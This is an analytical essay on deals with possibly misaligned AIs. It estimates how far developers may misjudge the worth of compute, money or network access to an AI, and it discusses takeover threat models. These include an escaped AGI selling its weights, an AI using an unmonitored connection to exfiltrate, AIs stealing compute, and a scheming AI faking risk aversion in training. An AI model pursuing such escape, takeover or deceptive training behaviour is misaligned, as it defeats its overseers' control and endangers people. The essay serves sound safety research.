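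A company negotiating with an easily satisfied AI can overestimate how much compute is worth to the AI in money and still underestimate what the AI would give in return for it. Suppose an AI needs $1 worth of compute to achieve everything it wants, has none, and has no other way to get it. It would accept $1 in cash instead of a month on a cluster, so a company that guesses the cluster is worth $2 million to it has guessed far too high. But the AI might hand over every security hole it knows about in return for that dollar, so a company that asked for one report would have asked for too little. The company can ask for too little in this way without giving the AI a dangerous amount of compute.

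An agent can always use more resources to pursue some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most goals are open-ended like this. He adds that extreme amounts of resources are harder and riskier to pursue than moderate ones, and says he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. His point about difficulty and risk has much less force in a negotiation, because the developer supplies the resource and the AI avoids most of both. His point about open-ended goals still applies, because the developer doesn't know whether its AI has one.

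Short-term goals also weaken the argument because they leave no time for reinvestment. In the earlier example, an AI that earns 10% a month when its company expects 5% is far ahead after two years, but after one month it has only about 5% more than expected. An AI that cares only about the current month therefore gains little from investing better than its company expects.

The size of the gap also depends on how unusual an AI's goals are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that an AI could count as misaligned because it puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If misaligned AIs are mostly like this, with otherwise human values, then money's value to people is a reasonable guide to its value to these AIs. Thorstad doubts that misalignment will be much more severe, partly because language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would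 give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave good reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable AI would do when pursuing its own goals.

Another of Thorstad's examples suggests that an AI could want resources even without instrumental convergence. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An AI that often needed compute or money during training could similarly come to want them for their own sake, and its demand might then have no natural limit. Thorstad thinks such errors are much less likely in systems trained on vast amounts of text, and points out that many known cases involve very simple agents.

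### What remains of the argument

If the critics are right, a developer can no longer argue that almost any AI would value compute highly and that its own AI therefore must. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) treats convergence as a conditional thesis and says that the criticisms change what researchers have to show empirically but don't remove the safety concern. For concessions, the conditional claim is that a resource is worth far more to an AI than people expect if the AI plans well, has a goal that the resource serves, and has few other ways to reach that goal. A developer would need evidence on whether its own AI meets each condition.

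A large gap is still possible even if most AIs have little use for the resource. Suppose a cluster is worth $200 million to one AI in ten, because of that AI's goal, and $1 million to each of the other nine. A company that thinks about the typical AI will estimate $1 million, but the average value is about $21 million.

The company also learns something about how much the AI wants the cluster from its answer. If the company asks for a report that would cost the AI the equivalent of $5 million, the nine AIs with little use for the cluster will refuse, and only the tenth will accept. The company's estimate is therefore about right for the AIs that refuse, but too low by a factor of 200 for the one that accepts. Acceptance is weaker evidence that an AI values the cluster highly if some AIs would have provided the report for nothing.

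## The argument that market prices and small payments keep the gap harmless

A buyer who can get something elsewhere at the market price has no reason to pay more, however useful it is to him. Compute has a market price, so an AI might give very little for a cluster even if it has far better uses for one than its developer can think of. A separate argument is that even if the valuation gap is large, developers can keep their payments too small for it to matter.

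### What a market price limits

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault may get more than $77 worth of use out of the cookie, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that humanity couldn't earn its sunlight by trading with superintelligent AIs. ($77 is about the same share of Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output.) But the same reasoning applies to an AI that wants compute, which won't pay more than the price it can get elsewhere, however useful the compute is to it.

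In the running example, a month on the company's cluster costs $1 million and is worth $20 million to the AI. Now suppose the AI could rent an equivalent cluster from someone else for $1 million. Without the company's offer, it would rent that one, so the offer is worth only the $1 million it saves. The company's guess of $2 million, which was a tenth of the true value, is now double it. The uses that the company failed to imagine no longer affect the offer's value, because the AI could have had them anyway.

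The price limits what the AI would give for the cluster, but not the damage it could do with it. If a month on the cluster carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of $30 billion in damage, that risk is the same whatever the rent. But if the AI really could rent elsewhere, the company wouldn't prevent the damage by refusing.

An AI might also find it cheaper to steal compute than to buy it. Yudkowsky stresses that trade isn't always more profitable than taking what the other side has. An AI that could steal compute at little risk would pay even less than the market price, which would narrow the valuation gap without making anyone safer.

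### Buyers with nowhere else to go

Arnault has money and access to shops. An AI confined to its developer's servers has no money, no bank account and no legal standing to rent anything, so the market price doesn't limit what it would give for compute. The first units may be worth far more to the AI than they cost.

Suppose an AI values its first 1,000 processor-hours at $50 each, the next 1,000 at $10 each and any more at $2 each, and the market price is $2 (all invented figures). An AI with an account would pay $2,000 for the first 1,000 hours, although they are worth $50,000 to it. Economists call the $48,000 difference consumer surplus. An AI with no account and only one possible supplier would do up to $50,000 worth of work for the same hours. A developer that used the market price and asked for only $2,000 worth of work would underestimate their value to the AI by a factor of 25. Once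 the AI has had 2,000 hours, the market price matches what further hours are worth to it, so the error is largest for the earliest grants to the AIs that have the least.

Prices still help us compare one concession with another. If someone can spend money on the AI's behalf, the AI should accept $1 million in cash instead of a cluster that rents for $1 million. But prices don't determine how much the AI would do in return for either.

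Some concessions have no market price for the developer to check, because only the developer can grant them. One is an unmonitored internet connection for an AI on the developer's servers. Another is more running time for the AI, if the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to itself.

### How little a risk-averse AI would accept

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It might still want paperclips or anything else, but a modest payment could stop it from gambling on a rebellion.

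Their example is an AI whose utility depends on its wealth $w$ in dollars:

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse the AI is. Utility starts at 0 and rises towards 1 but never reaches it, however much the AI has. The AI would accept or refuse the same gambles whether it had $1 or $1 million, so paying it more wouldn't make it more willing to take risks. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion.

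Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Success would bring so much wealth that its utility would be almost exactly 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it the promised $x$ dollars and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-\alpha x})>0.5$$

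This simplifies to $e^{-\alpha x}<1/51$, or

$$x>\frac{\ln 51}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, the present value of all future payments offered has to exceed $393.18, which Forethought rounds up to $394. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally would need over half the universe even if it were sure of payment. With a 51% chance of payment, it would need 0.5/0.51, or about 98% of it.

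The valuation gap in this model is very large when measured by what the AI would give up. Few people would guess that an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning everything. The proposal depends on that preference, because the developer offers almost nothing in exchange for the AI not attempting a takeover. Even if the developer paid a thousand times too much, it would spend only $394,000.

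The result depends much more on the AI's trust than on the size of the offer. If $p$ is the chance of payment and $q$ the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-q}$. The table applies this formula with $\alpha = 0.01$.

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
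| 50% | 50% | No sum is enough |

A much less risk-averse AI would also need a much larger offer. With $\alpha=0.000001$, the offer has to be about $3.93 million (Forethought says $3.94 million), or roughly $1,000 a day. This AI is almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small, so it values $1,000 for sure about as much as an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Forethought argues that the wage would still be affordable, because a day of superintelligent labour would be worth far more than $1,000.

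Forethought makes a similar calculation for a single task. Suppose that proving a safety-relevant conjecture would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. The payment makes a difference only in the 51% of cases where the AI doesn't take over, so the payment's utility has to be at least 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. An AI whose utility is linear in resources would want almost 2% of the universe. With $\alpha=0.01$, the AI would want $1.99.

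Finnveden considers several other ways humans and AIs might value resources, and not all favour deals. If humans and AIs were two united blocs that both valued resources linearly, any gain for one would be a loss for the other, and they would have almost nothing to trade. Diminishing returns on the human side wouldn't help much by themselves, because humans would still have to offer a huge share of the future and convince the AIs that they meant it.

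He is more hopeful about AIs that are linear in resources but have different goals and can't easily coordinate. Suppose twenty such AIs have a 50% chance of a joint takeover, and each is equally likely to end up in charge. Each can then expect 2.5% of everything from joining in, so a credible offer of 3% to one of them should be enough to make it expose the others. (The figures are invented.)

Finnveden thinks a promise would add little for an AI that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe, because some humans would probably reward it for its help anyway. It would be enough if one in a thousand people gave a thousandth of their resources. Forethought's calculation instead assumes that the AI gets nothing if humans break their promise.

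Finnveden also considers an AI that gets half of its possible utility from a tiny payment and the other half in proportion to its share of the universe. If it is certain of the tiny payment, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%. Adding 1% of the universe to the offer raises that threshold by half a percentage point. A small payment would therefore deter this AI from attempting a takeover only when the attempt would probably fail.

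### Whether training can produce such preferences

Developers can't assume their AIs will be risk-averse, so they would have to train them to be. Forethought suggests training AIs on choices between gambles, such as $4 for sure or an even chance of $10, and letting them spend what they win. Developers could train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes of up to $100,000. They can't safely train on a real opportunity to take over the world, so risk aversion learned from small gambles would have to carry over to an enormous one.

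In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then tested whether it also made them at astronomically high stakes. Forethought describes the generalization as substantial but imperfect. Thornley, who co-wrote the Forethought piece, also worked on the experiment.

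In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on four larger models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character with $\alpha=0.01$ and gave it to a frozen copy of each model. They then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond as the first would. The training situations were open-ended, but the main test used explicit menus of gambles.

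One question in the test asks the model to imagine that it has $70,000 in the bank. It can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses the $70,000 if either gamble fails. The target answer is the $28,000 gamble, although its average payoff is about $665,000 lower.

The method made the models substantially more risk-averse, but the results varied by model family. In the Gemma models, the preference carried over strongly to gambles over GPU hours. That matters for concessions because an AI could be risk-averse about dollars but risk-neutral about compute. The preference carried over more weakly to gambles over lives saved and money for another user.

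Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the decisions, for example by describing the odds in words or making the model act through a tool. The best version of each Qwen model then chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the menus. For Gemma, the models trained on the menus did as well or better. The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

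Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if its risk aversion is $\alpha=0.01$, but would steal if it were ten times as risk-averse.

The choices in the menu test are hypothetical, so the model wins and loses nothing. The experiments show that training can change which gambles a model chooses, which is weak evidence about what an AI would do with a real chance of seizing power. An AI that was already scheming could give risk-averse answers in training to protect goals that were linear in resources. Forethought acknowledges that such an AI would rebel once deployed, but hopes that AIs can learn risk aversion before they understand their situation well enough to scheme.

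### Whether small payments stay harmless

Forethought argues that paying an AI 10 cents a day wouldn't much increase its ability to take over. It expects AIs to run companies and advise world leaders anyway, and compares the developer to a dictator who gives his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine makes them less inclined to stage a coup without making them much more able to. An AI would also have reason to avoid suspicious spending, since the developer might shut it down. A very risk-averse AI would be reluctant to make the risky investments that could multiply its money.

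The figures support this argument for the most risk-averse AI. Forethought calculates that 10 cents a day is about 0.1% of what AI companies charge for a day's output from their best models, assuming 100 tokens a second. At those prices, a day's pay would buy the AI about a minute and a half of its own running time.

At $1,000 a day, however, the AI could buy enough output to keep nine or ten copies of itself running around the clock. This AI is almost neutral towards risk when the stakes are around $1,000, so it wouldn't be reluctant to invest a day's pay. The argument that small payments are safe is therefore strongest for AIs with a high $\alpha$, and a developer can't be sure that its AI is one of them.

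Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more than the minimum, in case the developer has misjudged the AI's risk aversion, its trust or its confidence in a takeover. It also recommends paying every running copy separately, since the copies may not care about each other's pay. For a million copies with $\alpha=0.01$, the minimum is about $394 million in present value, or $39 billion with a hundredfold margin. If the copies shared a goal and pooled their pay, the developer would have funded a very large organisation in 10-cent payments. Forethought notes that a developer could run fewer copies of an AI that turned out to be misaligned.

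Forethought's analogy also fits an AI that already has power better than one that has none. For an AI confined to a server, a small payment might be the first resource it controls. A developer also can't always make network access small, as it can with a payment, because one short message to the right machine could do more harm than a large amount of ordinary traffic.

Forethought rejects the idea of avoiding these dangers by paying the AI in points that the developer controls and training it to value them. The AI might care about both points and paperclips. It could be risk-averse about points but value the resources it needs for paperclips linearly, and would then still have reason to rebel.

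Small payments also do nothing to deter an AI that is almost certain it would succeed in a rebellion. If it puts its chances at 99%, it will cooperate only if it is more than 99% sure of payment. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that paying weaker AIs to cooperate would remove the warning that a failed rebellion gives, so the first AI to rebel would be too powerful to stop. The reply was that an AI could provide compelling evidence of misalignment for payment, which would serve as a warning without the damage. This works only if people find the evidence as convincing as a real attempt.

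### Vetting, escrow and trustees

Developers can also restrict what an AI does with its pay. Forethought wants payments to be as flexible as possible, but with humans vetting each request. Each restriction makes the payment less useful to the AI, so the AI may demand a larger one.

Vetting limits the AI to plans that the vetters approve. In the cluster example, the AI's best plan is worth $25 million with the cluster and $5 million without it. Suppose the vetters reject the $25 million plan, and the best plan they approve is worth $9 million. The cluster is then worth $4 million to the AI instead of $20 million, so the company's guess of $2 million is too low by a factor of two instead of ten. Vetting also narrows the gap because the AI has to reveal uses that the company hadn't thought of. It works less well if the AI can disguise a harmful plan as a harmless one, and the plans people understand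 least are the hardest to check.

In Forethought's model, even light vetting could ruin a deal. Suppose the AI expects a 51% chance of payment and a 10% chance that the vetters will refuse everything it wants to buy. Its chance of a useful payment falls to about 46%, which is below its 50% chance of a successful rebellion, so no sum would persuade it to cooperate. An AI with a 90% chance of payment could tolerate the same vetting, because its chance would fall only to 81%. Developers who want to restrict spending therefore need to be trustworthy and to tell the AI in advance what they will allow.

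Escrow means a third party holds the money until the AI has met its side of the deal. It's most useful for work that humans can't yet evaluate, such as research on how to align more powerful AIs. Forethought calculates that if the AI has to wait five years and discounts the future at 10% a year, the $394 offer has to rise to about $633.

The wait costs far more to an AI that could have invested the money well. An AI that could earn 10% a month would turn $1 into about $304 in five years, so it would lose most of the value of the payment if the money sat idle. Escrow therefore removes much of the valuation gap that comes from reinvestment. It also gives the AI more reason to doubt that it will ever collect, since society may change radically before the payment is due. An AI that cares only about the near future would get nothing from a delayed payment. That could be a problem for Dhoot and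 colleagues' training method, which increased all four models' preference for short-term rewards.

Forethought suggests, among other options, paying AIs through a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil their reasonable requests. The AI loses some control because the trustees decide what counts as reasonable, and it has to wait for people to act when it might have acted in seconds. But a trust can also make a payment worth more to the AI, because a developer that has handed money to independent trustees can't simply take it back.

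A trust would also have a bank account. Once its trustees could rent compute for the AI, the developer could use market prices to estimate what most later concessions were worth to the AI. Market prices still wouldn't help it estimate what the AI would have given in exchange for the trust's first funds, or the value to the AI of anything the trustees refuse to buy, such as an unmonitored network connection.

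## How large the gap could be: estimates under stated assumptions

Nobody appears to have measured the valuation gap. Researchers have begun to study how AIs value resources, mostly with hypothetical stakes, but have not compared the results with people's guesses.

The most direct way to learn what payment an AI would accept is to make it an offer. *Xodarap's Shortform* reports on a programme that offers AI models a cash bounty for revealing their own misalignment. In one December round, ten models from four companies each declined in all five runs and reported themselves as aligned. These refusals don't show what payment a model would accept, because a model with nothing to reveal would also decline. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its experimenters have a model choose between credits for itself and credits for another model,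 and adjust the exchange rate until its choice switches. This gives the rate at which the model trades its own credits for another model's, but there is no human guess to compare it with.

For now, the size of the gap can only be estimated from assumed inputs, so the two estimates below use simple models with every input chosen for illustration. They measure a grant's worth to the AI as the amount of money it would value equally if it had to spend that money at once on its final goal and couldn't use it to improve its position. The cluster example measured worth by the sum of money the AI would accept instead, but that would be circular for a grant of money, since any $1 million is worth $1 million.

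### Growth from reinvestment

Suppose a company grants its AI $1 million, and the AI invests the money for $T$ years before spending it on its goal. The company assumes a yearly return of $h$, but the AI can earn $g$. The AI keeps the proceeds with probability $s$ and otherwise loses everything, perhaps because someone seizes the account. The company takes its own good faith for granted and ignores this risk. If the AI is linear in resources, the ratio of the grant's worth to the company's estimate is

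$$s\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)^{T}$$

If $g$ is 100%, $h$ is 5% and $T$ is five years, the AI expects to turn the grant into $32 million, while the company expects $1.28 million, a ratio of about 25. If the AI has an even chance of keeping the money, the ratio falls to about 12.5. The table keeps $h$ at 5% and $T$ at five years.

| AI's yearly return | Ratio if the AI is sure to keep the money | Ratio if it has an even chance |
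|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 1.95 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 |

If an AI invests well, earning 10% or 20% a year, the gap after five years is small, and a 50% chance of seizure would reverse it. Time matters most when returns are highest. At 100% a year, the ratio is 1.9 after one year and about 630 after ten.

Seizure is easier to compare with growth when it is expressed as a yearly risk. If the AI has a chance $q$ of losing everything each year, the company underestimates the grant's value only while $(1-q)(1+g)$ is greater than $1+h$. An AI earning 10% loses its advantage at a yearly risk of about 4.5%, and an AI earning 100% loses it at 47.5%. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives fear of immediate expropriation as one reason an AI might have little use for money, even if it is allowed to spend it freely.

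The risk of seizure matters even more to a risk-averse AI. The less risk-averse of Forethought's two example AIs has an exponential utility function with $\alpha=0.000001$. It values an even chance of $32 million or nothing at only about $693,000, so the company's estimate of $1.28 million is almost twice what it should be. If the chance of keeping the money is 90%, the value rises to about $2.3 million, and the company's estimate is too low again.

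### Why high returns don't last

At a 100% annual return, $1 million would become about $1 trillion in twenty years and about $1,000 trillion in thirty, several times what the world produces in a year. The AI's return would have to fall long before then. A business eventually runs out of customers, and a trading strategy that doubles $1 million may fail with $1 billion because orders that large move the prices it relies on.

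Competition can lower returns much sooner. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, consider a world where investors see artificial general intelligence (AGI) coming and correctly predict its economic value. Investors then bid up the price of researchers and hardware until training a powerful model might return three times its cost, but not thirty times. The 32-fold growth assumed above is slightly more than the return they rule out. If the AI could only triple its money in five years, the ratio would fall from 25 to about 2.4. But they describe huge investments in training, and a small grant might earn more from opportunities too small to interest large investors.

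The company would also expect higher returns if AIs became common investors. Once similar AIs managed much of the world's capital, ordinary funds would earn high returns too, and anyone could look up those returns. If the AI earned 100% a year and the company expected 80%, the AI would have only 1.7 times as much money after five years as the company expected.

Even a large advantage in returns can take a long time to overcome a large difference in starting wealth. Xu and Shulman imagine an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's wealth. They say that if the employee's yearly growth rate were twice the fund's, the employee would catch up in 13 years. A reader called Hoagy objected that with returns of 10% against 5%, it would take 189 years (the correct figure is about 198). Thirteen years is roughly right only if the employee's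 wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's.

Hoagy also distinguished growth in existing capital from new capital that other people hand over, as clients do with the asset manager BlackRock. An AI that could attract clients or lenders might control a fortune without earning exceptional returns. It would owe most of that fortune to other people, but this might not matter if its goal were influence.

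### What an AI already has before any grant

Xu and Shulman use the hedge fund to argue that money is a poor measure of what a rogue employee has. The employee also knows the fund's trading strategies and could sell them to a rival. The strategies might be worth closer to 10% of the fund's total wealth than to 0.01%.

The main example is an AGI called Alice, which a company called Alpha spent $1 trillion to create. Alice escapes by uploading a copy of itself to the internet. Alpha has between a hundred and a million times as many ordinary resources as Alice. But Alice's weights are also valuable intellectual property. Beta, a company that wants to enter the same market, might buy them instead of training its own model.

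Xu and Shulman estimate that Alice's weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. They assume that a monopoly on the weights is worth one to three times the training cost, that competition halves the available profits, and that Beta expects to win 10% to 50% of the market. The product of these assumptions is at most $750 billion, so the $1.5 trillion figure seems to leave out either the halving from competition or Beta's 50% market share.

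Even $750 billion may be too high. Ben Pace, another reader, pointed out that two sellers can undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of production, which could reduce profits by much more than half. Xu replied that in theory perfect competition would push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, which is very low for software, but that he had found no data on what happens in practice in a brief search.

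If Alice could sell its weights for $50 billion, a $1 million grant would increase its wealth by 0.002% and would be very unlikely to determine whether it reached its goal. An AI confined to its developer's servers may have equally valuable weights but no way to sell them. It would need to get a copy out, find a buyer willing to deal with a rogue AI, and receive the payment. A concession that enabled one of these steps could be worth far more to the AI than it cost the developer.

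A further objection is that an AI might not need to accumulate resources. Donald Hobson, commenting on Xu and Shulman's argument, wrote that rivals can sabotage companies and steal or subvert their money, and that taking over the world might require just an insight and common lab equipment. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed and cited Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, who conquered far larger populations with small forces. If they are right, compound growth is a poor guide to how much power an AI could gain. A grant could then be much more valuable to an AI if it lacked only the money for lab equipment, or less valuable if it could steal the equipment.

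### A small change in the odds of a large prize

The other way a grant can be worth more than its face value is by improving the AI's chance of a very large prize. Suppose the prize is worth $10^{15}$ dollars, which might mean control of much of the future economy, and a $1 million grant raises the AI's chance of winning it by one in a million. To an AI that is linear in resources, the extra chance is worth

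$$10^{-6}\times 10^{15}=10^{9}$$

or $1 billion. A company that thought only of what $1 million could buy would be too low by a factor of a thousand.

Now suppose that the AI has no wealth and Forethought's exponential utility function, with $\alpha=0.000001$. The prize would bring its utility almost to the maximum of 1, so a one-in-a-million chance has a utility of about 0.000001. A guaranteed payment of $x$ is equally good if

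$$1-e^{-\alpha x}=10^{-6}$$

which makes $x$ about $1. This AI would much rather spend the $1 million on its goal directly. The grant is worth about its face value to the AI, and the company is right. But if the AI could use the grant only to improve its odds, a company that valued the grant at $1 million would be too high by a factor of a million.

The next table gives the worth of the same extra chance to AIs that value money in different ways.

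| How the AI values money | Worth of the extra chance |
|---|---|
| Linearly, without limit | $1 billion |
| Linearly up to $1 billion, and not at all beyond that | $1,000 |
| Logarithmically, as if it already had $1 million | $21 |
| Exponentially, with $\alpha=0.000001$ | $1 |
| Exponentially, with $\alpha=0.01$ | A hundredth of a cent |
| Only if it can spend the money this month, before it could win the prize | Nothing |

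An AI with logarithmic utility gains equally from each tenfold increase in its resources. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden supposes that a billion AIs split either a millionth or a tenth of the universe's resources. Each would have enough to run about $10^{39}$ digital human lives in the first case and $10^{44}$ in the second. An AI with logarithmic utility would therefore gain about eight times as much from going from nothing to the smaller share as from going from the smaller share to the larger one.

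An extra chance at the prize can therefore be worth $1 billion or nothing, depending on the AI's goal. It also matters whether the grant improves the AI's chance of winning. If the AI could win the prize just as easily without the money, or could not win it even with the money, the extra chance is zero and worth nothing to any AI in the table.

The linear AI's valuation is also proportional to the assumed change in the odds. If the grant adds one chance in a billion, that chance is worth $1 million, no more than the AI would get by spending the grant directly. If the grant adds one chance in a thousand, it's worth $1 trillion. Nobody knows how to measure such a change, and the AI might not know its size either. An AI that wrongly believed its chances had improved would still bargain as though they had.

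Competition should limit this kind of gain too. A $1 million grant that buys $1 billion in expected value has a thousandfold return, far above the threefold return that Xu and Shulman think a well-informed market would allow. They quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who applies the same reasoning to military power. If a given sum could train an AI that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller military advantage and used it to take the owner's resources.

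But most ordinary investors aren't looking for a chance to seize control of the world, so they wouldn't bid up the price of that chance as they would the price of a profitable company. Returns far above the market's are therefore most plausible for uses that the law or the developer would forbid. If so, the largest valuation gaps would tend to occur where a grant is most dangerous to the people making it.

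### How current models value larger sums

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on which row of the table is closest to current AIs. They asked models to choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying 50% less or 50% more than its average payoff. They varied the guaranteed sum to find where each model switched, and raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million.

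Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid a $10 gamble, and about 15% to avoid a $10 million one. Over the same range, Claude Sonnet 5's figure rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from almost nothing to about 8%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

At $10 million, the logarithmic AI in the table would give up about 12%, which is within the range of the four more cautious models. The exponential function fits less well, because matching Opus 5's answers would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.04 at $10 but about 0.00000013 at $10 million. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that these models would value the one-in-a-million chance at far less than $1 billion.

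There are good reasons not to take these estimates at face value. The stakes were hypothetical, and the prize of $10^{15}$ dollars is about a hundred million times the average payoff of the largest gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and recommend further work on very small chances of extreme payoffs. Their method also can't distinguish a model that dislikes risk from one that has little use for more money. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly decide by calculating expected values, which could reflect how a model solves a problem about gambles more than what it wants.

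Training can also change these preferences, as it did in the experiments on risk-averse characters. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the preferences they trained are coherent enough for a developer to buy the AI's cooperation. A developer that had trained its AI to be risk-averse would still need to know that the training had worked before relying on a valuation of $1.

### Money, compute and network access compared

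The growth estimate fits money best, because an AI can invest money for as long as it likes and the company can compare the assumed return with what professional investors earn. The company can also limit growth through the grant's terms. If the AI is barred from investing the money for five years and the money earns no interest, the grant is worth only 78% of what a company expecting 5% a year would estimate. If the company pays in its own shares and the AI has to keep them, both sides get the same return. They could still disagree about the shares' value, since a misaligned AI might know something about the company's products that shareholders don't.

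The odds estimate applies to money only if a lack of money is keeping the AI from the prize, as with an AI that needs $1 million to rent a laboratory. Another $1 million wouldn't change the odds much for an AI that already has a way to sell its weights for billions.

Compute time doesn't grow by itself, and the AI can't save unused hours on a cluster for later, so the value of a month there depends on the work the AI does. If the company expects $1.1 million worth of progress towards the AI's goal and the AI can make $2 million worth, the month is worth about 1.8 times what the company expects. The growth estimate doesn't apply to an isolated cluster, because the AI can't sell its work to pay for more compute. If it could sell each month's work for 10% more than the rent and spend the proceeds on more compute, it could afford about three times as much compute after a year.

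The odds estimate applies to compute when the AI needs a minimum amount for an important goal, such as training a more capable successor. If a training run needs 10,000 processors, an AI with 9,000 might give up a lot for another 1,000, while an AI with none might have little use for 1,000. Xu and Shulman suggest that investors might bid up the price of compute until training a model that could take over the world required most of the world's wealth. At such prices, $1 million would buy a negligible share of the training run.

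If compute prices rose, it would also matter whether a company had promised compute in dollars or in hours. Suppose it promises a million processor-hours, to be delivered in five years, and values them at today's rent. If rents rise tenfold by then, its estimate is too low by a factor of ten, even if the AI has no better use for the hours than anyone else.

There is even less evidence on how AIs value compute than on how they value money. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered models gambles over game tokens and told them that more tokens would mean more processor cores for future tasks. Opus 5 became more cautious when the cores were for itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same choices as before. Opus 5's caution would make sense if each extra core were worth less to it than the one before, but it could also come from a general habit of being more careful when a choice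 seems to have consequences.

The odds estimate fits network access much better than the growth estimate does, because a connection doesn't earn a return but may let an AI do things that were impossible before. An AI that can leave a connection unused loses nothing by having it if its existing options keep their value and become no harder or more expensive to use, a condition noted in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). There is no general upper limit on what the connection could be worth. If it comes with closer monitoring, the AI may lose options it had before, which could leave it worse off overall.

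Suppose that an unmonitored connection raises the chance that a confined AI can sell its weights by one in ten thousand, and that the sale would bring $50 billion, the bottom of Xu and Shulman's range. To an AI that values resources linearly, the extra chance is worth $5 million. If the company values the connection at its market price of, say, $100, its estimate is too low by a factor of 50,000. A company that considered the possible sale might assume a one-in-a-hundred chance and value the connection at $500 million, which would be too high by a factor of 100. If the AI has no interest in money or anything else outside its servers, both estimates are too high.

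## Whether human negotiators misjudge what they give away

The estimates so far assume what a company would guess about its AI. Evidence on how people actually guess is indirect and comes mostly from experiments on how people judge compound growth and how they bargain with someone better informed.

### Compound growth

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an air pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked some of them to use intuition to predict the figure five years later. The expected answer was 25,000. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Showing the figures as a curve didn't help.

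Hanjo Hamann pointed out in 2022 that the numbers don't follow an exact exponential function. Air pollution also doesn't have to grow exponentially, so some participants may have had good reason to expect slower growth. Teichman and Zamir accept that the original study was flawed, but say that many later experiments with different designs have found the same bias.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in real financial decisions. They used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total for a $1,000 purchase paid off in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200, for example, might say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only until the first instalment. Households with more of this bias borrowed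 more and saved less. They also used financial advice more and benefited more from it.

People often estimate growth by multiplying the rate by the number of periods, which ignores compounding. About a third of the participants did this in one experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe. If a company made the same mistake about $1 million that doubles every year, it would expect $6 million after five years instead of $32 million. At a return of 5% a year, it would expect $1.25 million instead of $1.28 million. The bias therefore adds much to the valuation gap only if the company already believes that its AI can earn very high returns. If the company expects 5% when the AI can earn 100%, correcting the arithmetic would still leave it expecting $1.28 million instead of $32 million, because it has the wrong rate.

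In the experiments, calculators and prizes of up to $75 made no difference to the bias, and advanced economics students still showed it, though less than others. But a company's finance department routinely does such calculations and has colleagues check them, so the findings are only an analogy for a written valuation. They are more relevant to quick judgments, such as how soon to act when an AI's holdings start to grow. Teichman and Zamir think the bias helps explain why many governments responded late to COVID-19, although governments had other reasons to delay.

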